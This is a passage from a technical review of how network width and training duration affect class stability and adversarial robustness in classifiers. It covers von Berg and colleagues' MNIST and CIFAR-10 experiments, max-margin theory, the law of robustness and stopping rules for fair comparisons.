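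This matters for the MNIST networks of von Berg and colleagues, which reached 99% accuracy after two to seven epochs. If longer training explains why the narrow networks looked more stable, class stability must rise during those early epochs. The max-margin theorem does not predict such a rise, because it concerns the minimum margin and applies only after the network has fit the training data. The fully connected network of Mickisch and colleagues became slightly less stable over its early epochs, though the two studies used different networks and a different set of attacks.

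### Scores that become steeper as they grow

Training with cross-entropy keeps raising the logit margin m, but the guaranteed distance to the decision boundary, m/B, increases only if the Lipschitz constant B grows by a smaller factor. Suppose m doubles from 10 to 20. If B rises from 5 to 6, the guaranteed distance increases from 2 to 3.3. If B rises from 5 to 15, the guaranteed distance shrinks from 2 to 1.3.

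In a fully connected ReLU network with L layers, a single output and no biases, the normalised margin sets a lower bound on the smallest input margin on the training set, however large B grows. For a given total weight norm ρ, B, taken here as the product of the layers' norms, is largest when every layer has norm ρ/√L, so it is at most (ρ/√L)^L. That input margin is therefore at least L^(L/2) times the normalised margin, and this bound rises whenever the normalised margin does.

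The guaranteed distance to the decision boundary can rise while the actual distance stays the same. In the earlier network f(x) = abx, the guaranteed distance is twice the normalised margin, so it rises with the margin during training, from 0.8 to 0.99, while the actual distance stays at 1. In a larger network, the guaranteed distance may be far below the actual distances, which could then shrink while the guaranteed distance rises.

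Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, measured how steep networks become during training. At each training image, they calculated the largest factor by which the network stretches a very small change to the input. They call the root mean square of these factors over the training set the empirical Lipschitz constant. It measures typical steepness at the training images and cannot exceed the true Lipschitz constant.

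They trained plain convolutional networks and ResNet-18s of many widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the training labels randomly changed. They used cross-entropy, momentum and a fixed learning rate, without batch normalisation or weight decay. The number of channels in the first stage set the width, and each later stage had twice as many as the one before. The smallest plain convolutional network that could fit all the training labels had 14 channels in its first stage, and the smallest ResNet that could do so had five.

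The constant started close to zero at every width, but then it developed in different ways:

| Width | Fit to the training data | Empirical Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| Well below the smallest that interpolates | Training error levels off above zero | Levels off early |
| Close to the smallest that interpolates | Reaches zero error only after long training | Rises throughout training and ends highest |
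| Well above it | Reaches zero error quickly | Rises until the fit, then only slowly |

For a wide network, the rise after the fit is slow enough that m/B can improve as the scores grow. Near the smallest width that interpolates, a faster rise could cancel or reverse that gain. Gamba and colleagues did not report logit margins over time, so we cannot tell from their curves how the ratio changed. The label noise probably made the effect stronger, because a network's output has to change sharply to give neighbouring images different labels.

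The guarantee depends on the steepest place between an image and the boundary, so steepness at the training images only partly determines it. Gamba and colleagues therefore also computed an upper bound on the true constant, the product of the norms of the layers. At the end of training, this bound was also highest near the smallest width that interpolates. The empirical constant followed the same pattern across widths on test images and on random noise.

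The same number of extra epochs may therefore affect class stability differently at different widths. Five more epochs might raise the average distance to the decision boundary in a wide network but raise it less, or even lower it, in a narrow one.

However, the ratio can fall even when distances to the boundary do not. Von Berg and colleagues point out that normalised co-stability, the average logit margin divided by the Lipschitz constant, depends on a network's scores as well as its decisions. For example, the scores x and x³ always have the same sign, so both put the boundary at zero. For inputs between −2 and 2, their Lipschitz constants are 1 and 12. An input at 1 has a score of 1 under both and lies at distance 1 from the boundary, but the guaranteed distance is 1 with x and 0.08 with x³. If training made a network's scores more like x³, normalised co-stability would fall while class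 stability stayed the same.

### Max-margin weights that are easy to fool

Deep networks approach directions that satisfy the KKT conditions for maximising the normalised margin. These conditions apply to the weights and do not require the decision boundary to be far from the data. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proved that, for one kind of data, every such direction gives a network that is much less robust to adversarial changes in its input than it could be.

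The data consist of k clusters in d dimensions. Each cluster has one of two labels, and its points scatter around a centre at distance √d from the origin. The centres are nearly at right angles to one another, so different clusters are far apart, and k cannot be too large relative to d. The networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units with biases, and training adjusts both layers.

A robust network exists for these data. It has one hidden unit per cluster, with incoming weights that point towards the cluster's centre and a bias that switches the unit off for inputs from other clusters. With high probability, it classifies a new point correctly, and changing its prediction takes a step longer than √d/8. No classifier can force the step to be longer than order √d, because the clusters are only that far apart.

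Gradient flow does not lead to this network. Frei and colleagues show that a network whose weights satisfy the KKT conditions classifies new points almost perfectly. But if each label has a fixed share of the clusters, a step of order √(d/k) changes nearly all the network's predictions. With many clusters, this step is much shorter than √d. The result holds for any number of hidden units, so extra width does not help. The same step, apart from its sign, changes the prediction for nearly every input and on every network that satisfies the conditions.

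A small calculation shows why a large normalised margin favours the fragile solution. The data has 10,000 dimensions and 100 clusters, half with each label. For simplicity, the cluster centres are exactly at right angles to each other and the clusters have no spread. One network follows the robust construction. The other has one hidden unit per class, with an incoming weight vector of length 1 that points along the sum of that class's centres. Both networks have outgoing weights of 1 or −1.

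| | One unit per cluster | One unit per class |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest logit margin | 2 | 14.1 |
| Squared norm of all weights | 500 | 4 |
| Normalised margin | 0.004 | 3.5 |
| Distance from a centre to the nearest point where the output is zero | 50 | 10 |

The second network's normalised margin is nearly 900 times as large because 50 clusters share one unit and the network needs no biases. But its decision boundary is five times closer, because an attacker can change the output by moving the input a little along all 100 centres at once, and the effects add up. In the first network, only one unit is active near a given centre, so moving along the other centres has no effect until the step is large enough to switch another unit on.

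The proof covers every solution of the KKT conditions, even those without the largest possible normalised margin. The conditions require each hidden unit's incoming weights to be a weighted sum of training inputs that activate it. Frei and colleagues used the near-right angles between clusters to show that all the clusters contribute amounts of the same order to the sum over units of each sign. The network is therefore sensitive to the directions of all k clusters, as a linear classifier would be.

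If the clusters are tight, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point is also accurate, and changing its prediction takes a step of order √d, so the fragility does not come from the data. An earlier proof by Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir covered only attacks on the training points and essentially required fewer training examples than input dimensions. Frei and colleagues extended it to new data and much larger training sets.

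Here both the average and the minimum distance are small, because the short step works on nearly all inputs. Class stability is therefore of order √(d/k) in the limit of training, although order √d is possible. The theorem compares the end of training with the best available network, not with earlier stages of the same run. It implies that a growing normalised margin need not lead to a robust network, but not that class stability falls as training continues.

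### Changing what the hidden units learn

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, argued that the problem depends on the activation function as well as on the training algorithm. They studied nearly the same data, with centres of length 1 instead of √d, and changed the output of each hidden unit to

ReLU(w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1).

With p = 1, this is an ordinary ReLU. For any p and an input of length 1, it equals the ReLU output multiplied by the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between w and x, so a larger p weakens a unit's response to inputs that point in a different direction from its weights. The network is homogeneous of degree 2 for every p.

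The change affects training most clearly at the start, when the weights are still very small and mainly change direction. With p = 1, every cluster of the right label that activates a unit pulls on it equally, and the unit turns towards their average. With p = 3, each cluster's pull is proportional to the square of its cosine with the unit's weights, so a cluster with a cosine of 0.6 pulls four times as strongly as one with a cosine of 0.3. As the unit turns towards the stronger cluster, the imbalance grows, so the unit tends to end up aligned with a single cluster.

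Min and Vidal proved that a network whose units point at the class averages fails against attacks of radius about 1/√K, where K is the number of clusters. For 100 clusters, that radius is about 0.1. If p is at least 2, a network whose units point at single clusters withstands attacks of radius up to about 0.71, regardless of K.

They did not prove that training produces these networks. Their theorem about training covers only the early turning phase and assumes that the training set consists of the exact cluster centres. They conjecture that, with small starting weights and enough data, gradient flow approaches the averaging network when p = 1 and the network of single clusters when p is at least 3 but not too large.

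Their simulation supports the conjecture. They trained networks of 2,000 hidden units on ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, with starting weights of about 10⁻⁷. With p = 1, the units with large weights pointed at the two class averages. With p = 3, they pointed at the ten cluster centres, and the network was much more robust.

The results on real images are encouraging, but less clearly connected to the theory. Min and Vidal used Adam and ordinary starting weights to train networks of 500 hidden units to decide whether an MNIST digit is even or odd, so each class contained five digits. Networks with larger p were more robust to changes in individual pixels and slightly more accurate on unaltered images. But the hidden units did not learn separate digits, so something other than the predicted mechanism must have contributed. Min and Vidal suspect the networks were more robust because their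 hidden features were more varied. They found a similar gain when they sorted the 256 categories of another image collection into ten arbitrary groups and trained the networks on features from a ResNet.

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) later proved the conjecture for ordinary ReLU networks in a closely related setting. They assumed cluster centres exactly at right angles to each other, small starting weights and a fixed output layer. Under gradient descent, each hidden unit's weights become an average of cluster centres, weighted nearly equally. Their proof covers a finite number of steps, whereas Frei and colleagues' proof describes a limit that training may approach only at a rate of 1/log t. The network can therefore become fragile long before its normalised margin is close to its final value.

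Li and colleagues also found a remedy that keeps the ordinary ReLU. If the training labels identify the cluster instead of only the class, a two-layer network learns the centre of each cluster. Merging its answers into two classes then gives a classifier whose robust radius is of order √d, the best possible. They report that more detailed labels also improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The max-margin theorem does not determine class stability even when its conditions hold, because class stability also depends on the activation function and on how detailed the labels are. Von Berg and colleagues say it is an open question whether gradient descent favours classifiers with higher class stability.

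## Did wider networks look less stable only because they trained for less time?

Unequal training time probably explains why stability at first fell with width in the 8-layer MNIST networks of von Berg and colleagues. The fall disappeared when networks of every width trained for seven epochs. But in that check, the widest networks trained for about five epochs after fitting the training data and the slowest for almost none, so it doesn't isolate the effect of width. The theorem behind the experiments can't settle the question either, because it limits how stable a network of a given size can be but doesn't predict which network training will find.

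### The law of robustness

In 2021, Bubeck and Sellke proved that a model needs many more parameters to fit noisy data smoothly than to fit them at all. Their universal law of robustness concerns regression, in which a model predicts a number instead of a class. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, restates it for a model f with p parameters, n training examples and d-dimensional inputs. If the average squared error of f on the training data is lower than the noise level by ε, then its Lipschitz constant L satisfies

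L ≳ ε√(nd/p),

where ≳ means "at least of the order of", ignoring logarithmic factors. With about as many parameters as examples, L must be of order √d. Keeping L constant as the dimension grows takes about nd parameters. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so nd is about 47 million.

The law assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that for any bounded function with Lipschitz constant L, the probability that its value differs from its average by t or more is at most 2e^(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c is a constant. A Gaussian distribution whose points lie at a distance of about 1 from the centre satisfies this with c = 1.

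Leaving out numerical constants, the argument has three steps.

1. Isoperimetry keeps f(x) within about L√(c/d) of its average for most inputs. In high dimensions, a smooth function is therefore nearly constant on the data.

2. To fit the noise, f must rise and fall with the random errors in the labels. For one function chosen in advance, the chance of matching n random errors well enough is about e^(−nε²d/(cL²)).

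3. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions. One of them is likely to match the errors only if p is at least about nε²d/(cL²), and solving for L gives the law, with c now included.

The law describes how these quantities scale but is of little use for a particular network. Peter's version has explicit but unoptimised constants, including a factor of 1/512. For the narrowest 8-layer MNIST network of von Berg and colleagues, √(nd/p) is about 15, so with c = 1 the guaranteed lower bound on the Lipschitz constant would be below 0.03.

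### The version for classifiers

A classifier has no finite Lipschitz constant because its label jumps at the decision boundary. Von Berg and colleagues use class stability, S, instead. For two classes labelled 1 and −1, they start from the signed distance to the boundary, which is positive on one side, negative on the other, and changes by at most 1 when the input moves by 1. They then replace the jump with a ramp that rises from −1 to 1 as the signed distance goes from −S/2 to S/2. The ramp has slope 2/S and matches the classifier except within S/2 of the boundary. Isoperimetry implies that few inputs lie that close if S is large.

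Putting 2/S in place of L in the argument above gives, for p ≥ n,

S ≲ (1/ε)√(cp/(nd)).

Here ε is the lowest error rate that any classifier in the family has on new data, minus the fitted classifier's error rate on its training data. (The full bound also has a term of order √(c/d), which matters mainly when p is close to n.) High stability therefore requires p to be of order nd. The proof covers a finite family of classifiers and defines p as the logarithm of their number. If each parameter is rounded to a fixed precision, this logarithm grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

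The table shows how the ceiling changes with width in the 8-layer MNIST networks. The parameter counts leave out biases and batch normalisation.

| Width | Parameters | Share of nd | √(p/(nd)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.22 million | 0.5% | 0.07 |
| 256 | 0.66 million | 1.4% | 0.12 |
| 512 | 2.2 million | 4.8% | 0.22 |
| 1,024 | 8.2 million | 17% | 0.42 |
| 2,048 | 31 million | 66% | 0.81 |
| 16,384 | 1,892 million | 4,022% | 6.3 |

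The ceiling rises 12-fold between widths 128 and 2,048, but the last column gives only relative values because the constants are unknown. Peter describes the classification law with a weaker ceiling, of order p/(n√d). Von Berg and colleagues prove this form before adding two mild conditions, that the input space is connected and that the region of one class includes its boundary.

Adding parameters cannot always increase class stability. If the data form a single isoperimetric cloud and a classifier gives each label to half of it, class stability is at most of order √(c/d), however large the model is. For a Gaussian cloud, the most stable boundary is a flat one through the centre, with a class stability of 0.8/√d. A classifier on such data can exceed this order only by giving nearly every input the same label, with exceptions in tiny regions around individual training examples. Data in separate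 clusters, such as one for each class, allow larger distances to the decision boundary, and von Berg and colleagues note that their framework extends to mixtures.

Class stability is not enough to extend the proof to infinite families, because a tiny change in the parameters can reverse every label. For example, the scores 0.01 tanh(x) and −0.01 tanh(x) have nearly equal parameters and the same boundary at zero, but they give opposite labels everywhere else. Von Berg and colleagues therefore prove a similar law for normalised co-stability, which is the average logit margin divided by the Lipschitz constant. This measure is small when the scores are close to zero relative to their steepness.

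### Does the theorem apply to MNIST?

The theorem applies only to data on which even the best classifier in the family makes enough mistakes. Von Berg and colleagues require ε to exceed 2√(2 log(2/δ)/n), where δ is the probability that the conclusion fails. For 60,000 images and δ = 5%, the threshold is 2.2%. So even for a network with no training errors, the theorem applies only if every network with the same architecture, whatever its weights, would misclassify more than 2.2% of new images.

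The widest MNIST networks do not meet this condition. Wu and Yu's network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units misclassified only 1.8% of the test images, and a network with eight layers of 2,048 units could compute the same function by passing those hidden values through unchanged. The MNIST experiments can therefore illustrate the predicted trend but do not test the theorem. The condition is more plausible on CIFAR-10, where the fully connected networks classified only around 50% of the test images correctly, although training might have missed better weights.

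Even where the theorem applies, it gives only a necessary condition for stability. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, showed that meeting this condition can be enough for one kind of model but of no help for another. They studied regression and measured sensitivity, which is the length of a test input times the length of the model's gradient at that input. A robust model's sensitivity stays bounded as the problem grows.

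One of the models Bombari and colleagues studied is a random features model, a two-layer network in which the first layer keeps its random starting values and training changes only the output weights. They proved that its sensitivity grows at least as fast as the sixth root of the number of examples if the activation function is smooth and its average slope on Gaussian inputs isn't zero. Multiplying the number of examples by 64 doubles this bound, and adding units doesn't lower it. The proof assumes that there are more units than examples or input dimensions, and that the input dimension is high relative to the number of examples.

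The other model is the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a network by a linear function of its weights near their starting values. With an even activation function, one that gives x and −x the same output, its sensitivity is of order √(nd/p), which matches the law's lower bound. Both models fit the data by minimising squared error, so the difference in sensitivity comes from the model and its activation function.

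An experiment would contradict the law of robustness only if a network were more stable than the law's ceiling allows. A fall in stability with width is therefore compatible with the law, and a rise would not confirm it.

### How the networks trained, and how their stability was estimated

Von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with widths of 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048. On CIFAR-10 they also trained convolutional networks with widths up to 1,024. Another group of MNIST networks used step-function units, whose output jumps between two values. They trained the fully connected networks with batch normalisation and the combination of Muon and Adam already described, stopping at 99% training accuracy. They ran each configuration with five random seeds, and the plots show means and standard deviations.

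To estimate class stability, they attacked the test images with several methods, including DeepFool and PGD, at radii of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0. According to their appendix, they recorded the length of the smallest successful change, but according to the main text, they recorded the smallest successful radius. The difference could matter for distant boundaries. Under the second description, an image 1.1 from the boundary would be recorded as 2.0, because they tested no radius between 1.0 and 2.0.

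The normalised co-stability results use Lipschitz constants estimated with ECLIPSE, a method that works through each network in stages, so they depend on how accurate ECLIPSE is at each width. The step-function networks have discontinuous scores and no finite Lipschitz constant, so only class stability makes sense for them.

### The result that went the other way

In most configurations, stability increased with width. On CIFAR-10, both measures rose in the fully connected networks and eventually levelled off, and class stability also rose in the convolutional networks. On MNIST, stability rose in the 4-layer networks and in those with step-function units. Von Berg and colleagues suggest that the curves level off because the most accurate possible classifier has a finite stability, so exceeding it would reduce accuracy.

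The exception was the 8-layer ReLU networks on MNIST, in which stability at first fell as width increased. Von Berg and colleagues attributed this to training time. The number of epochs needed to reach 99% fell steadily with width, from up to seven for the narrow networks to two for the widest. They argued that cross-entropy keeps increasing margins on examples that a network already classifies correctly, so a network that stops training sooner should have smaller margins.

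Two experiments tested the explanation. The first extended the widths to 16,384. Beyond a certain width, the networks needed about the same number of epochs, and in that range stability rose with width. The second trained networks of all the original widths for seven epochs, and stability rose with width across the whole range. Normalised co-stability followed the same pattern in both experiments.

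The results with wider networks are consistent with the explanation, but also with others. For instance, narrow, deep networks might behave unusually for a reason unrelated to training time, and stability could still rise among the wide ones.

The seven-epoch experiment is more informative. The slowest networks trained for about seven epochs under both stopping rules, so their stability should have been about the same. Some wider networks were less stable than the slowest ones when training stopped at 99%, but more stable than them when it continued to seven epochs. Unless chance differences between runs explain the reversal, the extra epochs must have made those wider networks more stable.

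The published figures compare networks of different widths but do not track any single network across epochs. Plotting class stability after each epoch would test the explanation directly. It would also help explain the apparent conflict with the results of Mickisch and colleagues, whose fully connected MNIST network became slightly less stable after its first epoch.

### Margins that grow before the fit

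Post-fit training cannot explain the difference in stability in the original comparison, because every network stopped at about the point it reached 99%. The narrow networks' extra epochs all came before that point, when the theorems about margin growth do not yet apply.

A similar mechanism could still operate on individual images. Suppose that a narrow network classifies 97% of the training images correctly after one epoch and needs six more to reach 99%. During those six epochs, training on cross-entropy continues to raise the scores of the 58,200 images that were already correct. A wide network that stops after two epochs has less time to raise these scores.

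However, higher scores do not guarantee larger distances. Training on the remaining 3% may also move the boundary closer to other images, as Mickisch and colleagues found on Fashion-MNIST. The seven-epoch experiment suggests that the extra epochs increased distances overall in the wider MNIST networks, but most of those epochs came after 99%, so we can't tell from it what the narrow networks' extra epochs did before 99%.

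### Equal epochs, unequal post-fit training

Von Berg and colleagues trained every network for seven epochs, which they say separates the effect of network size from differences in training duration. Their epoch counts imply that the networks still differed in how long they trained after reaching 99%. A network that reached it after two epochs received five more, or about 1,175 steps, while one that needed all seven received almost none. If training after that point increases stability, this experiment favours the wide networks.

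In a made-up example, a narrow network reaches 99% after seven epochs with a class stability of 1.00, and a wide one reaches 99% after two epochs with a class stability of 0.90. Both gain 0.05 in class stability with each further epoch.

| When both networks are compared | Narrow network | Wide network |
|---|---|---|
| On reaching 99% | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| After seven epochs in total | 1.00 | 1.15 |
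| Five epochs after reaching 99% | 1.25 | 1.15 |

The wide network is more stable after the same total training, but less stable at the same level of fit or after the same amount of post-fit training. The first two rows match the direction of the MNIST results among the narrower networks. Von Berg and colleagues did not run the comparison in the third row, so we can't tell from their results whether width would still help there. If stability rises quickly at first and then levels off, the wide network could be more stable in that row too.

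An epoch also changes networks of different widths by different amounts. With the same learning rate and inputs of equal size, one Adam step on the output layer can change a score 16 times as much at width 2,048 as at width 128. This may be one reason the wide networks reached 99% sooner.

The networks with widths up to 16,384 avoid most of these problems. When two of them needed the same number of epochs, they had about the same amount of training, both in total and after fitting the data. Their results are therefore the better evidence that width itself is associated with higher stability, though only for very large networks.

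Even there, the match may not be exact, because faster networks could have finished well above 99%. If training stops only at the end of an epoch, a network that reaches 99% early in its second epoch continues for up to 235 more steps, nearly half of its total training.

Von Berg and colleagues report the seven-epoch experiment only for the 8-layer MNIST networks, where the original result disagreed with their expectations. In a 2025 workshop version of the paper, they had already reported from preliminary experiments that stability increases with model size. Testing only the unexpected result could leave a similar distortion undetected in the other results. For example, stability rose in the 4-layer MNIST networks under the 99% rule, and unequal training could have made that rise look smaller or larger than it would after equal training.

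### Could the limit on the attack radius explain the fall?

The limit of 2.0 on recorded distances affected fewer than 10% of images at every network size. If attacks failed on 10% of images and the true distances for those images averaged 3.0, the reported class stability would be 0.1 too low.

The limit is unlikely to have caused the fall on MNIST, because the fall occurred at small widths, where the attacks failed less often. In the seven-epoch experiment, the limit could have hidden part of the wide networks' gain.

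Von Berg and colleagues call their estimates conservative lower bounds because of the limit of 2.0, but the estimates could also be too high. A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest boundary, and a failed attack may have missed a boundary within the limit. If the attacks are less effective on large networks, part of the apparent gain from width could come from the measurement.

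### Equal epochs on artificial data

Von Berg and colleagues report only one fixed-epoch comparison beyond MNIST, on a linear classification task with artificial 784-dimensional Gaussian data. They measured how many epochs a 4-layer network of width 128 needed to reach 99% training accuracy, then trained the wider networks for the same number. All of them reached 99%. As on MNIST, the networks that fit the data faster therefore trained for longer afterward.

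They repeated the experiment with several variances. For the two smallest, stability rose with width and then levelled off. For the larger variances, stability fell at sufficiently large widths, even though all the networks had trained for equally long.

Von Berg and colleagues link the change to isoperimetry, since the constant c grows with the variance. But if a larger variance only rescales the inputs, then distances, √c and the theorem's ceiling all grow by the same factor, so the law does not explain why the curve would change shape. The cause may instead be how larger inputs affect training, or the attack radii if these did not grow with the data. Von Berg and colleagues say that confirming the pattern would require more widths and more complex datasets.

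### Which way might training time bias the CIFAR-10 results?

Von Berg and colleagues report no fixed-epoch comparison on CIFAR-10, where training times may have differed much more. They excluded the 8-layer fully connected network of width 128 because it had not reached 99% training accuracy after 400 epochs, or about 78,000 steps. They do not report how many epochs the networks of other widths needed.

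The exclusion makes sense for a study of networks that nearly interpolate their data, but it leaves only four widths in that series and removes the network in which a long training time would have been most visible. The exclusion also suggests that the narrowest remaining networks may have needed many more epochs than the widest.

If the narrow networks did train for longer, the direction of the bias depends on whether the extra epochs raised or lowered their stability. Suppose the widest network's class stability is 0.2 higher than that of the narrowest remaining one. If extra training raised the narrow network's stability by 0.1, the difference would have been 0.3 without it, so the reported trend would understate the benefit of width. If extra training lowered the narrow network's stability by 0.1, the difference would have been only 0.1 without it, so the trend would overstate the benefit.

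Von Berg and colleagues' explanation for MNIST implies that the comparison understated the stability of wider networks. But the extra epochs on CIFAR-10 came before the networks reached 99% accuracy, and most evidence about that period suggests the opposite. Mickisch and colleagues found that the average distance to the decision boundary generally declined after an early peak in both a convolutional and a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, as it did on Fashion-MNIST. They warn that longer training might make a model less robust. Wu and Yu also found that the average distance fell in all three of their CIFAR-10 models. In Gamba and colleagues' experiments with noisy labels, networks barely large enough to fit the data kept becoming steeper throughout training.

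The reported rise on CIFAR-10 is therefore more likely to overstate the effect of width than understate it. This conclusion is tentative because all three studies predate Muon, and a different optimiser could change how distances develop.

Some of the rise in class stability may also come from test accuracy, which increased with width on CIFAR-10. Class stability includes misclassified images, which Mickisch and colleagues found much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones. If correctly classified images lie at an average distance of 0.5 and misclassified ones at 0.2, raising test accuracy from 50% to 55% increases class stability from 0.35 to 0.365, even if neither average changes. Reporting stability separately for the two groups would remove this effect, but not the possible bias from training time.

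## Which stopping rule makes a comparison between sizes fair?

No stopping rule makes training equal in every respect for networks of different sizes. Wide networks usually fit their data in fewer steps than narrow ones, so a rule can equalise the fit or the number of steps, but usually not both. Researchers can measure each network's robustness throughout training and check whether the sizes rank in the same order under several rules. How much the results differ between rules depends partly on the learning rate, because using the same rate for every width can itself make wide networks learn faster.

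### Why wide networks usually fit sooner

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that the number of steps a language model needs to reach a given test loss falls steeply as the model grows. In *Train Large, Then Compress* (2020), wider and deeper transformers reached the same performance as small ones in fewer steps and less wall-clock time. In *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017), adding filters to one layer of a convolutional network also reduced the number of training epochs.

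Part of the reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose that a score is the sum w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ over the n units of the last hidden layer. A gradient step on an example with pull q changes each weight wᵢ by ηqhᵢ, where η is the learning rate, so the score changes by

ηq(h₁² + … + hₙ²).

If a typical hᵢ is equally large at every width, this change is proportional to n. The starting scores do not grow in proportion to n, because the terms wᵢhᵢ have random signs before training and mostly cancel. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) explains that a training step aligns the weights with the units' outputs, so the terms then add up.

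The same calculation over all the weights and all pairs of training examples gives the neural tangent kernel, a table of how far a step on one example moves the score of another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the case where the kernel stays fixed and training minimises squared error. The training error then splits into independent parts, and each part shrinks as e^(−λt), where λ is one of the kernel's eigenvalues. A part with λ = 1 falls to 1% of its starting size after 4.6 units of time, and a part with λ = 0.01 takes 460. Doubling the kernel halves both times, as doubling the learning rate would.

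Width can also speed up training in a way that the learning rate does not explain. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, compared the kernels of networks of different widths. The eigenvalues hardly changed with width, but in narrow networks a larger share of the task fell into the parts with small eigenvalues, which are learned more slowly. For example, suppose two networks both have eigenvalues 1 and 0.1, and the part with eigenvalue 0.1 makes up 10% of the wide network's starting loss and 20% of the narrow one's. The loss of each part shrinks as e^(−2λt), where λ is its eigenvalue, so the wide network reaches 1% of its starting loss after 11.5 units of time and the narrow one after 15.

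Wider networks don't always fit faster. In one experiment on MNIST digits in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), smaller networks appeared to fit faster. The scaling in that experiment kept the kernel from growing with width, but the kernels of the smaller networks grew during training, which has the same effect as raising the learning rate. Wide networks, whose kernels are more stable, can in principle tolerate a higher learning rate. A comparison of step counts has to account for both effects.

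### Scaling the learning rate with width

Von Berg and colleagues used the same learning rate at every width, so some of their wide networks' head start may come from that choice. In the standard parameterisation, the size of the starting weights depends on the width, but the learning rate need not. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* shows that in extremely wide networks with this parameterisation, either the scores blow up or the learning rate is so low that training barely changes the hidden features.

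The paper proposes the maximal update parameterisation, or µP, which changes every layer as much as possible while keeping the scores bounded. In the last layer, µP divides the sum by √n. The gradient for each weight then also contains a factor of 1/√n, and one step changes the score by ηq(h₁² + … + hₙ²)/n, which is about the same at every width. Adam needs a different correction because the size of its steps barely depends on the size of the gradient. If the score is the plain sum, Adam's learning rate for these weights must be proportional to 1/n.

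With µP, Vyas and colleagues obtained nearly identical loss curves at different widths. For ResNets trained on CIFAR-5m, a set of five million images similar to CIFAR-10, the curves matched from a width of about 128 for a full pass through the data. On ImageNet, the curves nearly matched at widths near 512 over four passes, while a language task required widths of about 4,000. Small fully connected networks also had matching curves under µP but not under the standard parameterisation.

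If two loss curves coincide, equal steps and equal loss select the same moments in training, so the choice between the two rules hardly matters. But the training curves differed across widths in the setting that matters most for margins after interpolation. When Vyas and colleagues trained networks for many epochs on 200,000 of the CIFAR-5m images, the networks came close to zero training error, and their performance on the training set no longer converged as width increased, although their performance on test images still did.

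µP doesn't make all widths learn equally fast on hard tasks either. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) tested transformers similar to the language model GPT-3, with widths from 256 to 32,768 and the same settings throughout. The wider models matched or beat the narrower ones at nearly every point in training, although the test used only one random seed. The paper did not find this consistent advantage under the standard parameterisation.

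Another option is to tune the learning rate separately for each network. *The Effect of Network Width on the Performance of Large-batch Training* (2018) trained each network for two epochs at every candidate rate, kept the rate with the lowest training loss, and then counted the epochs needed to reach a fixed accuracy or loss. This gives every architecture a fair chance to fit quickly, but the rate that fits fastest may not give the largest margins.

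Batch size seems less likely to distort a width comparison on MNIST. In *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (2018), the width of a fully connected network had little effect on how the number of steps to a target error depended on batch size, so the ratio between the step counts of two widths should be similar at different batch sizes. Width had a larger effect on this relationship in transformers trained on text.

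### A ranking that reverses

An example with invented numbers can show how much the stopping rule matters. Suppose a network's margin after t steps is its limit minus 3/log t, the form that the linear theory gives for late training. Suppose also that a narrow network has a limit of 1.00 and fits its data after 7,000 steps, while a wide one has a limit of 1.05, fits after 2,000 steps, and takes four times as much compute per step.

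| Rule | Narrow: steps | Narrow: margin | Wide: steps | Wide: margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when the data are fitted | 7,000 | 0.661 | 2,000 | 0.655 |
| Equal steps | 7,000 | 0.661 | 7,000 | 0.711 |
| 5,000 steps after the fit | 12,000 | 0.681 | 7,000 | 0.711 |
| Equal compute | 7,000 | 0.661 | 1,750 | 0.648 |
| Training without end | No limit | 1.00 | No limit | 1.05 |

When each network stops as soon as it fits the training data, the narrow one has a margin of 1.00 − 3/8.854 = 0.661 and the wide one has 1.05 − 3/7.601 = 0.655. The narrow network's margin is 0.006 larger because its 5,000 extra steps add 0.056, while its lower limit reduces the margin by only 0.05. If the wide network also trains for 7,000 steps, it has the larger margin, at 0.711. It would match the narrow network's 0.661 about 240 steps after fitting, or roughly one epoch on MNIST with batches of 256.

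The example assumes that the margin rises and that the two curves have the same shape. If the measure falls during training, as the average distance to the boundary did in most of Wu and Yu's models, the extra steps put the narrow network at a disadvantage instead.

### Equal accuracy

Stopping at 99% training accuracy fixes the share of training images that each network gets wrong, but not the training time, the loss or the confidence of the correct predictions. This rule suits the question of how robust a network is when it has just learned its task. Narrow networks usually take longer to reach 99%, which favours them if the robustness measure rises with further training and works against them if it falls.

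Checking the accuracy after every 50 steps, instead of once per epoch, would keep fast networks from finishing well above 99%.

### Equal epochs

With equal batch sizes, training every network for the same number of epochs gives each one the same number of updates and the same number of passes over the data. This is the natural choice for someone who has a fixed training recipe and wants to know which size to use. But the networks that fit the training data soonest then train the longest after fitting it, as the wide ones did in the seven-epoch control of von Berg and colleagues. If that extra training raises the measure, the rule favours those networks.

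Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) rejected equal epochs for this reason in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks to find out which properties of a trained network predict its generalisation gap, the difference between its errors on new data and on the training set. When they stopped training after a fixed number of epochs or iterations, some networks learned faster and fitted the training data more closely. The training loss alone could then predict the gap well, so any measure that merely tracked the loss would have looked informative.

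They preferred a target loss to a target accuracy for two further reasons. Training error was noisier than cross-entropy during training, and once it reached zero, it no longer distinguished between networks.

### Equal training after the fit

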